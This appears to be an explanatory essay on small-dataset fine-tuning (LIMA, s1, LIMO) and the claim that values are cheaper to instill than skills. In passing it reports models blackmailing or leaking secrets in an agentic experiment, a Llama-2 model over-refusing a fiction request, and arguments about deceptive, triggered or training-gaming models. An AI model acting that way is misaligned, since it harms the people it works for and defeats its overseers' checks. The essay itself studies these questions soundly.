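# Thousand-example reasoning fine-tuning and the claim that values are uniquely cheap to instill

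## What does it mean to instill a skill or a value with a thousand examples?

Developers first train a large language model on trillions of words of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples that show how they want it to behave. In the extreme case, this set has only about a thousand examples. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a capable chat assistant this way in *LIMA*, and such results encouraged the view that human values take less training to instill than skills do. In early 2025, *s1* (2025), by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, and *LIMO* (2025), by Ye, Huang and colleagues, obtained large gains in contest mathematics from training sets of about the same size. Whether these gains undercut the view about values depends on what a thousand examples can change in a model and on what people mean when they say a model has a value.

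### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token; software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the model text, mostly from the web, and adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) states that Qwen2.5, the model family s1 started from, was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens.

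Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions, even when it has the relevant fact. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name, then ran on about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, answered with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

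An instruction-tuned model is a base model that has had this sort of further training, which can be extensive. Qwen2.5's developers used more than a million fine-tuning samples and then several stages of reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring outputs more likely. The LIMA team fine-tuned a base model on its thousand examples, while the s1 team used its thousand to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that had already been through both kinds of training.

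Both teams used supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Someone collects prompts, each with a response worth imitating, and training continues on those pairs with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Developers usually mask the prompt, which means that they leave its tokens out of the loss, so that the model trains only on producing responses. They also take smaller steps: Lambert puts the usual learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, at one to two orders of magnitude below that of pretraining. The loss, which training pushes down, is

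L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is a prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of its response, and θ is the model's parameters. The sum runs over all M response tokens in a batch of examples. Averaging over unmasked tokens, as in *Supervised Fine-tuning for Geometry-aware Instruction-following* (2025), gives a long response more weight than a short one. Each term is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is zero when the model was certain of that token and grows as the probability falls. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) treats each term as a length, which in base two is the number of bits needed to send the token to someone who already has the model.

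The response "56." to the prompt "What is 7 × 8?" might come to three tokens: the number, the full stop and a marker that ends the response. If a base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.01, their losses in natural logarithms are 0.22, 0.69 and 4.61, which average 1.84. Most of the loss comes from the end marker, because a base model tends to carry on writing. Fine-tuning that raises only the marker's probability, to 0.9, lowers the average to 0.34 without teaching the model any arithmetic.

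If the 0.8 and the 0.01 are swapped, the model stops neatly but gives "56" one chance in a hundred. The loss is still 1.84, but now training has to supply the multiplication. The loss doesn't depend on which of these the model lacks, or on whether the example teaches a skill or a value. If the response were a refusal to help someone find a stranger's home address, the calculation would be the same.

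### Reasoning traces and distillation

In most assistant training the response is just the answer, but in s1 and LIMO it was mostly a reasoning trace. This is the long written working that a model produces before its answer, including its checks and corrections. Ye and colleagues define the orderly core of a trace as a sequence of logical deductions that connects the question to the answer. The working helps because each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so intermediate results stay available, and because a longer trace means more computation on the problem.

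Actual traces are less orderly than the definition suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues print one in which their model counts the letter r in "raspberry". The model goes through the word letter by letter, gets two and is about to stop. The researchers' software then suppresses the marker that ends the working and inserts the word "Wait", and the model goes back to the question, counts again and gets three. The s1 training set holds about 4.7 million tokens in its thousand examples, so a typical example contains several thousand tokens of this kind of text.

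People rarely write out their thinking at such length, so the s1 team sent its questions to a Google model, Gemini Flash Thinking, and kept the traces and solutions it returned. Training a model on the output of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation, and the other model is called the teacher. Lambert points out that the word also has a narrower technical sense, in which the student model trains on the probabilities the teacher gives to many candidate tokens. The s1 team had only the teacher's text. In the loss above, y is therefore what Gemini wrote, and fine-tuning raises the probability of Gemini's way of approaching a problem.

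### Teaching an ability and eliciting one

Fine-tuning can improve a model by teaching it something new or by elicitation, which means bringing out a latent ability, one that pretraining made possible but that the model did not show by default. The president question is an easy case of elicitation, since the base model had plainly learned the name already.

Most cases are harder to interpret. Donoway and colleagues observe that, before fine-tuning, a model may score the same on a test whether an ability is latent or absent. The difference matters a good deal for the resources training requires. A little data may be enough to surface a latent ability, so actors with few resources could do it. If the ability is absent, training has to provide information the model lacks.

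A definition of instilling should not depend on guessing what is "in" a model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) uses accessible support, the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets of sampling, search and training. Nonzero probability is too weak a test, because language models give it to a vast number of token sequences, including ones nobody will ever see them produce. Some accessible behaviours turn up on nearly every try, while others are rare on a single attempt but appear if one samples many times and keeps the best. Beyond these are behaviours that require a run of individually improbable steps, which ordinary sampling will not reliably get through. On this account, training elicits a capability when it makes accessible behaviours more frequent, and creates one when it changes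 which behaviours are accessible.

In Li and Liu's mathematics, fine-tuning matches the demonstrations by multiplying the probability of a response by p_demo / p₀, where p_demo is its frequency among the demonstrations for that prompt and p₀ is its probability under the starting model. If p₀ is one in a hundred, the factor is at most a hundred, and "making it more frequent" is a fair description. As p₀ approaches zero, the factor grows without limit, and it no longer makes sense to describe the change as reweighting existing behaviour. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea and do not claim that a single procedure can measure it. What counts as accessible also depends on the sampling budget. A laboratory can draw enough samples to find a behaviour that appears once in ten thousand, but a user who asks once is unlikely to see it.

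So the training method alone does not settle whether fine-tuning adds a behaviour or amplifies one the base model already has. Although SFT looks like pure imitation, Li and Liu argue that good enough demonstrations can transmit behaviour the student would not have produced alone, and a stronger teacher's traces are an obvious candidate. Lambert describes post-training (everything after pretraining) as mostly amplifying valuable behaviours in the base model, but he expects this to hold only for light recipes, not for the compute-heavy training of frontier models.

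### Three tests

Three benchmarks recur in the evidence on reasoning.

| Test | Questions | Worth of one question | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3.3 points | 0.1% |
| MATH500 | 500 | 0.2 points | close to 0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.5 points | 25% |

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students whose top scorers can go on to the national olympiad. Every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so grading is trivial and lucky guesses are rare. But with only 30 problems, scores are noisy. A model with a 50% chance of solving each problem has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so about one run in three would score outside the range from 41% to 59%. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that scores can change significantly between runs even with the same random seeds, because tiny numerical differences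 grow over thousands of tokens. A gap of one or two problems between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better, while a doubling is hard to attribute to luck.

MATH500 gives steadier scores, but its problems are easier. Its 500 problems come from the dataset in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), which has 12,500 high-school competition problems rated from 1 to 5 for difficulty, with answers that a program can check by exact match. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct already scored 84% on MATH500 before the s1 team fine-tuned it, which left little room to improve.

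GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level, four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so it gives some indication of whether training aimed largely at mathematics carries over to other subjects. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Diamond includes only questions that both of two expert annotators answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. On the larger set of 448 questions from which Diamond comes, non-experts scored 34% with more than half an hour of web access on average. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 69.7% for experts with doctorates on Diamond itself.

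That made it a demanding test in early 2025, but it no longer is. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists a top score of 95.45%, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models. Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as "clearly saturated". The benchmark is still useful for comparing a 2025 model before and after fine-tuning.

### Three ways for a model to have a value

A contest mathematics test measures the skill almost directly, because a model that reliably gets the right answers can do the problems. A value, such as honesty or not harming bystanders, is a standard for choosing what to do, and a model can meet it in some respects but not others.

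In the weakest sense, a model has a value if it can describe the value and judge by it. Asked whether a manager in a story was wrong to hide a safety report, it says yes and explains why. This ability is the easiest to test and possibly the easiest to instill, since any large sample of human writing contains many moral judgments.

Acting on the value in familiar settings requires more, because the model itself has to respond well to a request that conflicts with the value and resembles its training examples. The LIMA training set included just 13 prompts with some toxic or malevolent content, for which the researchers wrote full or partial refusals with reasons. Zhou and colleagues then tested the model on 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of the responses safe. The model responded safely to six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was only implicit.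 Thirty prompts is a small sample, but even in this sample the model behaved worse as cases became less obvious.

In the most demanding sense, instilling a value means that the model keeps acting on it in unfamiliar settings or when another goal conflicts with it. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, recounts an experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who placed models from several developers in a fictional company and gave them harmless business goals and access to email and sensitive information. They then introduced a conflict, such as a change in the company's direction. In some cases, models from every developer resorted to malicious acts such as blackmail or leaking confidential material to competitors. The same models did well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgment.

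*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) directly compares a model's judgments with its actions. The model first judges what is right in a scenario from a third person's point of view, then acts as the agent in a matching scenario. A model that condemns an act and then commits it shows a judgment–action gap, which psychologists have studied in people for decades. More reasoning does not reliably close the gap. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that models stated with the dialogue they generated across 4,941 scenarios, and found that the mismatch persisted when the models reasoned explicitly first. A test that asks a model only for its opinions can therefore show that it has a value in the weakest sense, but cannot settle whether it has the value in the other two.

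Training on about a thousand examples has produced strong results in contest mathematics. Earlier, a thousand examples had seemed enough to make a model behave well, and some people concluded that values are easier to instill than skills. Given the mathematics results, either some skills are just as easy to instill, or the number of examples was never a good measure of how hard it is to instill a skill or a value.

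## Why did small training sets suggest that values are cheap?

The asymmetry claim is that developers can instill values in a model with far less data or effort than capabilities require. Its supporters have argued for it in two ways. The first argument starts from what values are and how people acquire them, and doesn't depend on any training run. The second, which s1 and LIMO challenge, starts from experiments in which a small fine-tuning set improved a model's behaviour.

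### Millidge's five reasons

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the first kind of case in a May 2024 post. He was answering a common claim in writing on AI risk, that a system's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment, meaning its having the goals people intended. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, quoted in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025), training corrects a system's wrong beliefs because they lead to wrong predictions, but nothing in the world corrects goals that match the intended ones only in the situations that came up in training.

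Millidge thought the opposite more likely. As Byrnes summarizes this side, people find it much easier to work out what they want than to make it happen, so they can give an AI preferences about things nobody knows how to do yet. For example, Byrnes is against making a super-plague even though he has no idea how to make one.

Millidge's reason closest to engineering practice concerns reward models, which developers train on human judgments and then use to score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning. A reward model is often just a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of the main model's internal states. It works with little training effort, which suggests that the main model already represents most of what the scoring needs. But the small layer depends on billions of pretrained parameters, so its size is a poor measure of how complicated the values are. Reward models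 can also be unreliable. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which reward models did almost no better than chance on contrasting instructions. Millidge acknowledged that a model optimized heavily against a reward model might find outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

He also argued that uncertainty about values is easier to live with than uncertainty about how to do something. A system that can't tell whether an outcome is good can assume that it is bad and will generally do fine, but caution won't help a system build a bridge if it doesn't know how. Millidge granted that caution has drawbacks for agents that have to explore, and it has drawbacks for assistants too. Lin and colleagues report that Llama-2-70b-chat, a Meta model trained with human feedback, refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.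 Refusing when in doubt is an easy rule to learn, but a model can follow it without being able to distinguish real murder from fiction.

A more theoretical reason is that judging is easier than generating. Checking a proof takes far less work than finding one, and computer scientists have many similar results. Millidge thinks people can likewise judge whether an imagined situation would be good much more easily than they can find a way to reach it. The comparison is fair when the judge can see everything relevant, as a proof checker can, but a plan doesn't come with all of its consequences written out.

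Millidge draws the other two reasons from human life. The first is that most human problems arise because people don't know what they want or can't bring it about, and very few because they mistake bad situations for good ones. The second is that children know what they want well before they are good at getting it. Both are impressions rather than measurements, and the second concerns wants that children already have, whereas a developer needs a system to adopt someone else's.

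These reasons depend on the view that a model picks up people's values during pretraining, because people discuss values constantly and the model learns to predict what they write. Millidge concluded that values come almost for free, and added that language models' moral judgments aren't obviously worse than people's. This is good support for the weakest version of the claim, which concerns only describing values and judging by them. He was more cautious about the rest, and wrote that he didn't completely understand how to instill values in an agent that acts partly on trained habit and partly by planning.

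### The argument from simplicity

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already made a related argument in *AI is easy to control*, a late-2023 essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They wrote that a society's values can't be very complex, because almost everyone in it shares and understands them. Science can keep getting more complicated because people divide the work, but every child has to learn the society's values within a few years. They expected a model to learn such simple values early in training, and argued that an AI that learns morality first will then want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful.

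The main reply is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a capable AI will easily learn human values, and guesses that a description of them would fit in less than a gigabyte. It then compares two systems, one that wants what its trainers want and another that wants something unrelated and understands that it must score well in training to get it. Both give the answers that score well, so nothing in the training signal favours the first.

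Pope replies to this criticism that he and Belrose meant that training can easily connect human values to a system's decisions, and more easily than it can connect other things the system might decide by, not merely that an AI would know those values. If so, a system that keeps learning would become aligned before it became able to destroy civilization. So the dispute is about the order in which a system acquires goals and dangerous abilities. The argument from simplicity can't settle that alone, because scoring well in training is also a simple goal.

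Belrose and Pope also held that current language models are already very good at morally evaluating the complex actions a superintelligence might take. The reply on the forum is that a model can evaluate the consequences presented to it, but seeing all the consequences of a plan takes intelligence as well as knowledge of what people would say. This is also a problem for Millidge's point about judging.

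The fact that children learn good values is weaker evidence that values are easy to instill in AI than it seems. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, argues that people are kind and want to fit in largely because of innate drives that evolution gave them. These drives help parents a great deal in raising decent children, but a language model starts without them. Byrnes agrees that the drives are simple and guesses that those behind compassion amount to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows what that code is. He also thinks Pope and Belrose's arguments hold only for AI trained in much the same way as today's language models.

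### From eighty examples to a thousand

Meanwhile, researchers had been getting large effects from small fine-tuning sets, including in an early experiment on values. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 80 questions and answers. They first wrote down positions on sensitive topics, for instance that the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty, and a professional writer then wrote answers consistent with those positions. Seventy of the questions were on broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing, and only ten were on topics where the model had done badly. No answer was longer than 340 words, so the answers totaled at most about 27,000 words.

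Human raters, who didn't know which model produced each answer, judged that the fine-tuned models followed the positions significantly better than the originals. As a control, Solaiman and Dennison also fine-tuned models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, and these did worse than the models trained on the 80 answers. The largest model's scores on most capability tests stayed within 1% of the original's. The gain in ratings grew with model size, up to 175 billion parameters, as one would expect if larger models had learned more that the examples could bring out. But the raters judged only answers to questions on the same kinds of topic as the ten targeted examples. Fine-tuning also replaced some biases with others. In the models' descriptions of women, for example, the characteristic words changed from "Mom" and a slur to "Independent" and "Tomboy".

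*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) made the case in terms of computation. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. For a model of the same size, the paper reports 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for training with reinforcement learning, or 0.1% and 1.6% of the pretraining figure. This comparison doesn't show that values take less computation to instill than skills, because pretraining gives the model everything it knows, including whatever it knows about values. Showing that would require comparing fine-tuning for a value with fine-tuning for a skill.

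LIMA made small fine-tuning sets famous in 2023. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's base model LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in all, without reinforcement learning. They took 400 examples from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 answers themselves, in a uniform tone. They selected the outside examples carefully. For instance, a Stack Exchange answer had to have a score of at least 10, run to between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and avoid the first person.

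Zhou and colleagues argued from these results for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the claim that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment training teaches it which of the formats it has learned to use with people. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. Other experiments in the paper fit this. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter version on up to 16 times as much Stack Exchange data, the scores that ChatGPT gave its answers levelled off. With the number of examples fixed at 2,000, filtering for quality raised the scores by half a point on a six-point scale. After the team added 30 conversations to the original thousand examples, the model's failures in live chats fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

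"Alignment" in this hypothesis means answering like a good assistant. One of the thousand examples explains the difference between a minimum and an infimum, and only 13, all refusals, respond to harmful requests. Readers who cared about values could fairly find the model's 80% score on sensitive prompts encouraging, but the experiment was mostly about general helpfulness.

### How good was LIMA?

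Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers compare LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. Workers could prefer either answer or decide that neither was significantly better. In the abstract, Zhou and colleagues combine the ties with the cases where workers preferred LIMA, and report that LIMA's answer was equal or preferred to that of GPT-4, then the state of the art, in 43% of cases.

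| Other model | LIMA preferred | Neither | Other preferred | LIMA's share without ties (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

The estimates in the last column come from *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023. It assumes that workers who reported a tie had a preference too slight to report, and estimates how often each side would have won had they been forced to choose. Dropping the ties altogether gives LIMA an even lower win rate against GPT-4, 24%. Either way, the 43% overstates how well LIMA did.

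The comparison with Alpaca is more reliable, and it is the most useful of the five. Alpaca 65B was the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, so the difference between the two comes from the fine-tuning data. A thousand carefully chosen examples worked better than 52,000 ordinary ones, which is good evidence that quality matters more than quantity for producing answers people like. The comparison doesn't show how much of GPT-4's lead came from better pretraining and how much from more alignment training.

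The critic also complained that the researchers ran no standard benchmarks, wrote most of the test prompts themselves, and tried the sensitive prompts only on LIMA, so nobody knows whether 80% was a good score for a model of the time. Several commenters thought the criticism was overstated. One pointed out that the general-knowledge benchmarks the critic wanted test capability, which alignment training rarely improves, and another considered human evaluation better than most benchmarks.

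The critic also made a theoretical argument that fine-tuning on a thousand good answers can't rule out a deceptive model. Text on the internet comes partly from harmful and deceptive people, so a base model can imitate them, and a deceiver who behaves well until some trigger appears would write the same thousand answers as an honest assistant. A commenter objected that the hypothesis was never about eliminating bad responses. Another thought that "alignment" covered two very different standards. A model could be called 99.7% aligned because 99.7% of its responses are good, in which case it will misbehave about once in every 300 requests. A 99.7% chance that the model will always be safe, whoever is asking and however hard they try, is a far stronger assurance, and LIMA's safety test measured only the weaker standard.

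### Which words fine-tuning changes

Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback, with its base model token by token. They had the chat model answer 1,000 prompts and checked how the base model ranked each token it chose, given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's top choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the exceptions were stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However", or words that open a refusal or a warning, such as "cannot" and "sorry". The models mostly agreed on the tokens for names and facts. They differed most in the first few tokens of an answer and agreed more as it went on.

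This is good evidence that the chat model's knowledge came from pretraining. It is weaker evidence that alignment training changed little, because the researchers gave the base model the chat model's own words up to each point, so it never had to start a refusal on its own. Where values are concerned, a single early token can matter more than the hundred that follow it. For example, one model may begin its reply to a would-be burglar with "Sure" and another with "I cannot". Given the same opening, they might agree on nearly every later token, but when each writes its own opening, only the first helps with the burglary.

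Lin and colleagues then did without fine-tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a description of a good assistant and three sample exchanges before the user's question, 1,011 tokens in all, and lets the base model continue the text. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses on a five-point scale. The base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, against 4.44 for the version its developer had fine-tuned. Llama-2-7b's safety score was 1.57 with a plain template, 4.29 with URIAL's three examples and 4.97 with eight. The larger Llama-2-70b scored 4.88 on safety with only one example, which was about renewable energy and contained no refusal. Its caution must therefore have come from the description of an honest and harmless assistant, together with what it had learned in pretraining.

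No other result from 2023 supports the asymmetry claim better, at least if "values" means acting well on familiar kinds of request. The same study also seemed to support the other half of the claim, because open models were weak at mathematics and coding compared with OpenAI's, with or without URIAL. Lin and colleagues said fine-tuning might still be necessary for both.

### The argument in steps

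Set out in full, the inference from small training sets to cheap values runs like this:

1. A base model that has trained on about a thousand examples, or has three in its prompt, behaves like a helpful and mostly harmless assistant.
2. So few examples can't add much, so they mainly bring out what the model learned in pretraining.
3. A model that behaves like this has human values, or a good part of them.
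4. Developers can therefore instill values with very little data.
5. **Unstated:** no comparably small set of examples would give a model a difficult skill.
6. Values are therefore cheaper to instill than skills.

Steps 1 to 4 don't mention skills. Without step 5, the argument shows at most that values take little training data to instill, which is compatible with skills taking just as little. Step 3 is also shaky. It seems plausible largely because "alignment" can mean either good manners in an assistant or good values in an agent, and an 80% score on 30 prompts doesn't justify inferring the second from the first.

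Step 5 was easy to leave unstated while the evidence seemed to favour it. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models of several sizes on standard benchmarks as the number of fine-tuning examples grew. Performance followed a power law, in which each doubling of the data brings a similar proportional gain. In mathematics and multi-step reasoning, a handful of examples gave the models the right style of answer, but their scores kept rising with more. The paper concludes that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) still describes style as levelling off after as few as 100 examples while reasoning keeps improving with more.

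But step 5 fits badly with step 2. Under the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, pretraining supplies capabilities as well as knowledge, so a few good examples might bring out a skill just as they bring out a manner of speaking. LIMA had already shown a modest case of this, when 30 examples greatly improved the model's ability to hold a conversation over several turns. So anyone who used the hypothesis to explain why values took few examples had some reason to expect the same of skills. The rising scores of 2024 came from particular models and examples, and they didn't settle whether as many examples would be needed if the examples were better or the base model had seen more mathematics in pretraining. Part of the confusion was over what "superficial" meant. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which proposes a formal definition, notes that supporters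 had variously pointed to few examples, few changed parameters and good prompts.

None of Millidge's five reasons uses the number of fine-tuning examples. The closest is his point about reward models, which concerns their size and the effort of training them. The other four, which are caution under uncertainty, the ease of judging and two observations about people, would be just as strong or weak if LIMA had needed a million examples. A model that learns contest mathematics from a thousand solutions therefore doesn't refute any of the five. It is more of a problem for his remark that models pick up values in pretraining with almost no extra effort, since they may learn a good deal of mathematics the same way.

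## What did s1 and LIMO do, and what did they find?

Contest mathematics was a good test of whether a small set of examples can also teach a model a difficult skill. In 2024 OpenAI had introduced o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers and does better the more it writes. OpenAI said it used large-scale reinforcement learning but didn't publish the method. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1 with R1, which it also trained with reinforcement learning, using millions of samples and several training stages. Muennighoff and colleagues looked for the simplest way to produce a similar model, while Ye and colleagues wanted to show that good reasoning doesn't take much training data. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

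### How the s1 team chose its thousand examples

The s1 team collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half were mathematics problems from websites, and 12,000 came from MATH, the source of MATH500. The rest included science olympiad problems, law-school admission questions and 999 crossword puzzles. The team also added two small sets: 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability, and 23 brain-teasers like those trading firms use in interviews. Gemini Flash Thinking then wrote a reasoning trace and a solution for every question, and the team removed questions whose wording overlapped with its three tests.

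The team then filtered for quality, first dropping questions on which the Gemini service had returned an error (leaving 54,116) and then those with formatting faults, such as references to missing images (leaving 51,581).

To filter for difficulty, the team had two Qwen models try every question, one with 7 billion parameters and the other the 32-billion-parameter model the team planned to fine-tune. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, compared their attempts with reference solutions. The team discarded as too easy any question that either Qwen model got right, leaving 24,496.

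Claude also sorted these questions into fields, using an American Mathematical Society classification that covers some other sciences as well. A program then repeatedly picked a field at random and drew one question from it. The question with the longest trace in the field had about an even chance of being drawn, the next longest about one in four, and so on, with the odds halving each time. The program stopped when the dataset, named s1K, held 1,000 examples. The largest fields in s1K are geometry (109 questions) and number theory (98), but it also has 41 questions in biology and 32 in quantum theory.

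The random draw supplied only 616 of the thousand examples, because the team had already reserved 384 places for examples from datasets it trusted. The selection algorithm takes every past AIME or GPQA question that Gemini answered correctly, plus MATH problems that Gemini solved with especially long traces. None of these questions appears in the tests, but more than a third of s1K comes from the same three sources, so the test scores are a weaker sign of general improvement than the dataset's range of fields suggests.

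Many of Gemini's solutions are also wrong. A later Claude model judged only 53.6% of those in s1K correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the incorrect ones because they wanted to capture the reasoning process more than the right answers. The examples therefore can't have taught mainly a stock of correct solutions.

### Training and budget forcing

Training for five passes over the thousand examples took 315 parameter updates and 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7 chip-hours. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours.

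When the team cut every training example off at 4,096 tokens, 74% of them lost their endings, which often included the answer. The resulting model solved 30% of the AIME 2024 problems, while a model trained on complete examples from the same questions and teacher solved 50%. The model trained on the shortened examples also wrote about three times as much, averaging 20,721 tokens of working per problem. The team thinks a model trained on fewer endings gets less practice in moving from its working to an answer.

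The team paired this training with budget forcing, a way to control how much a model reasons before it answers. To impose a maximum, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, which makes the model answer. To impose a minimum, the software suppresses that marker and can add the word "Wait", as it did when s1 recounted the letters in "raspberry".

On AIME 2024, s1 solved 15 of the 30 problems without intervention, 16 with two forced continuations, and 17 with four. The gains had levelled off by six continuations, and suppressing the end-of-thinking marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word made little difference. With two continuations, s1 solved 16 problems using "Wait" and 15 using either "Hmm" or "Alternatively".

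Muennighoff and colleagues also emphasized a curve in which s1's accuracy rises with the length of its reasoning. In *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, Wu (2025) capped the reasoning of four models at shorter and shorter lengths. Accuracy fell in all of them, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had not trained on long traces. A rising curve is therefore easy to produce by cutting a model off before it finishes, and it isn't evidence that s1K taught the model anything. Adding the word "Wait" gave erratic results. The score of s1 rose at the fourth repetition and fell at the fifth, as the model changed its answers to the same few problems back and forth. Wu illustrates this with a model asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, which starts with the wrong answer, corrects itself after one "Wait" and returns to the wrong answer after another.

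Budget forcing is a minor part of the result. Fine-tuning let the model solve seven more AIME problems, and budget forcing then let it solve two more.

### How s1 scored

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (starting model) | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 without budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1 with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
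| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 44.6% | 85.5% | 73.3% |

Fine-tuning alone raised the number of AIME problems the model solved from 8 to 15 and cut its errors on MATH500 from 80 to 37. The final AIME score is close to the 60.0% the team measured for the Gemini model that wrote the traces. The starting model still fell well short of s1 when the team ran it up to 64 times on each problem and took the most common answer. But a majority vote finds only answers that a model gives often, so we can't tell from this whether good solutions were rare in the starting model or missing altogether.

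In the abstract, Muennighoff and colleagues report that s1 beats o1-preview, an early version of o1, on competition mathematics "by up to 27%". This is a relative figure, based on AIME scores of 56.7% for s1 and 44.6% for o1-preview. The gap is 12 percentage points, or between three and four problems, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size on a 30-problem test. Chance is a less likely explanation for s1's lead on MATH500, another test of competition mathematics, where it got about 37 more of the 500 questions right. The same is true of o1-preview's lead on GPQA Diamond, where it was clearly better at graduate-level science and got about 27 more of the 198 questions right.

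The AIME lead also failed to carry over to a newer contest. The s1 project shares its models on Hugging Face under the account simplescaling, and its model card gives scores on the first of the two AIME exams for 2025, which came out after s1. s1 scored 26.7% and o1-preview 37.5%. The exam has only 15 problems, so the gap is one or two problems, too small to show that o1-preview was better. The card also lists o1-preview at 40.0% on AIME 2024 instead of 44.6%, so published scores for the same model can differ by more than one problem.

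A week after releasing s1, the team trained a second model, s1.1, on the same thousand questions, using reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 instead of Gemini's. With budget forcing, the two models tied on AIME 2024. On the full AIME 2025, s1.1 solved 15 of 30 problems, while s1 solved 8 on its own and at most 11 with "Wait". Since the questions were the same, the gain came from the new traces. The team also tried traces from Claude 3.7, which worked less well than R1's.

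### Would any thousand examples have worked?

Muennighoff and colleagues tested their selection method by training the same starting model on other subsets of the 59,000 examples. The 1K-random set contained a thousand examples drawn at random from the traces that had passed the quality filter. The 1K-diverse set was spread evenly over fields without regard to difficulty, the 1K-longest set contained the thousand longest traces, and 59K-full contained all 59,000 examples.

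On AIME 2024, the model trained on s1K solved 15 problems, the 59K-full model 16, the 1K-random model 11 and the 1K-diverse model 8. The starting model also solved 8 before any fine-tuning, so training on a thousand long traces from a strong teacher, on a wide range of subjects, did not measurably improve its contest mathematics.

The table gives the team's 95% confidence intervals for how much each model's true performance differs from that of the s1K model, with the AIME figures converted into numbers of problems.

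| Training set | AIME 2024 (problems) | MATH500 (points) | GPQA Diamond (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1K-random | 8 fewer to 1 fewer | −4.8 to 0.0 | −12.6 to +2.5 |
| 1K-diverse | 12 fewer to 3 fewer | −4.0 to +0.2 | −10.1 to +5.1 |
| 1K-longest | 11 fewer to equal | −5.0 to −0.2 | −5.1 to +10.1 |
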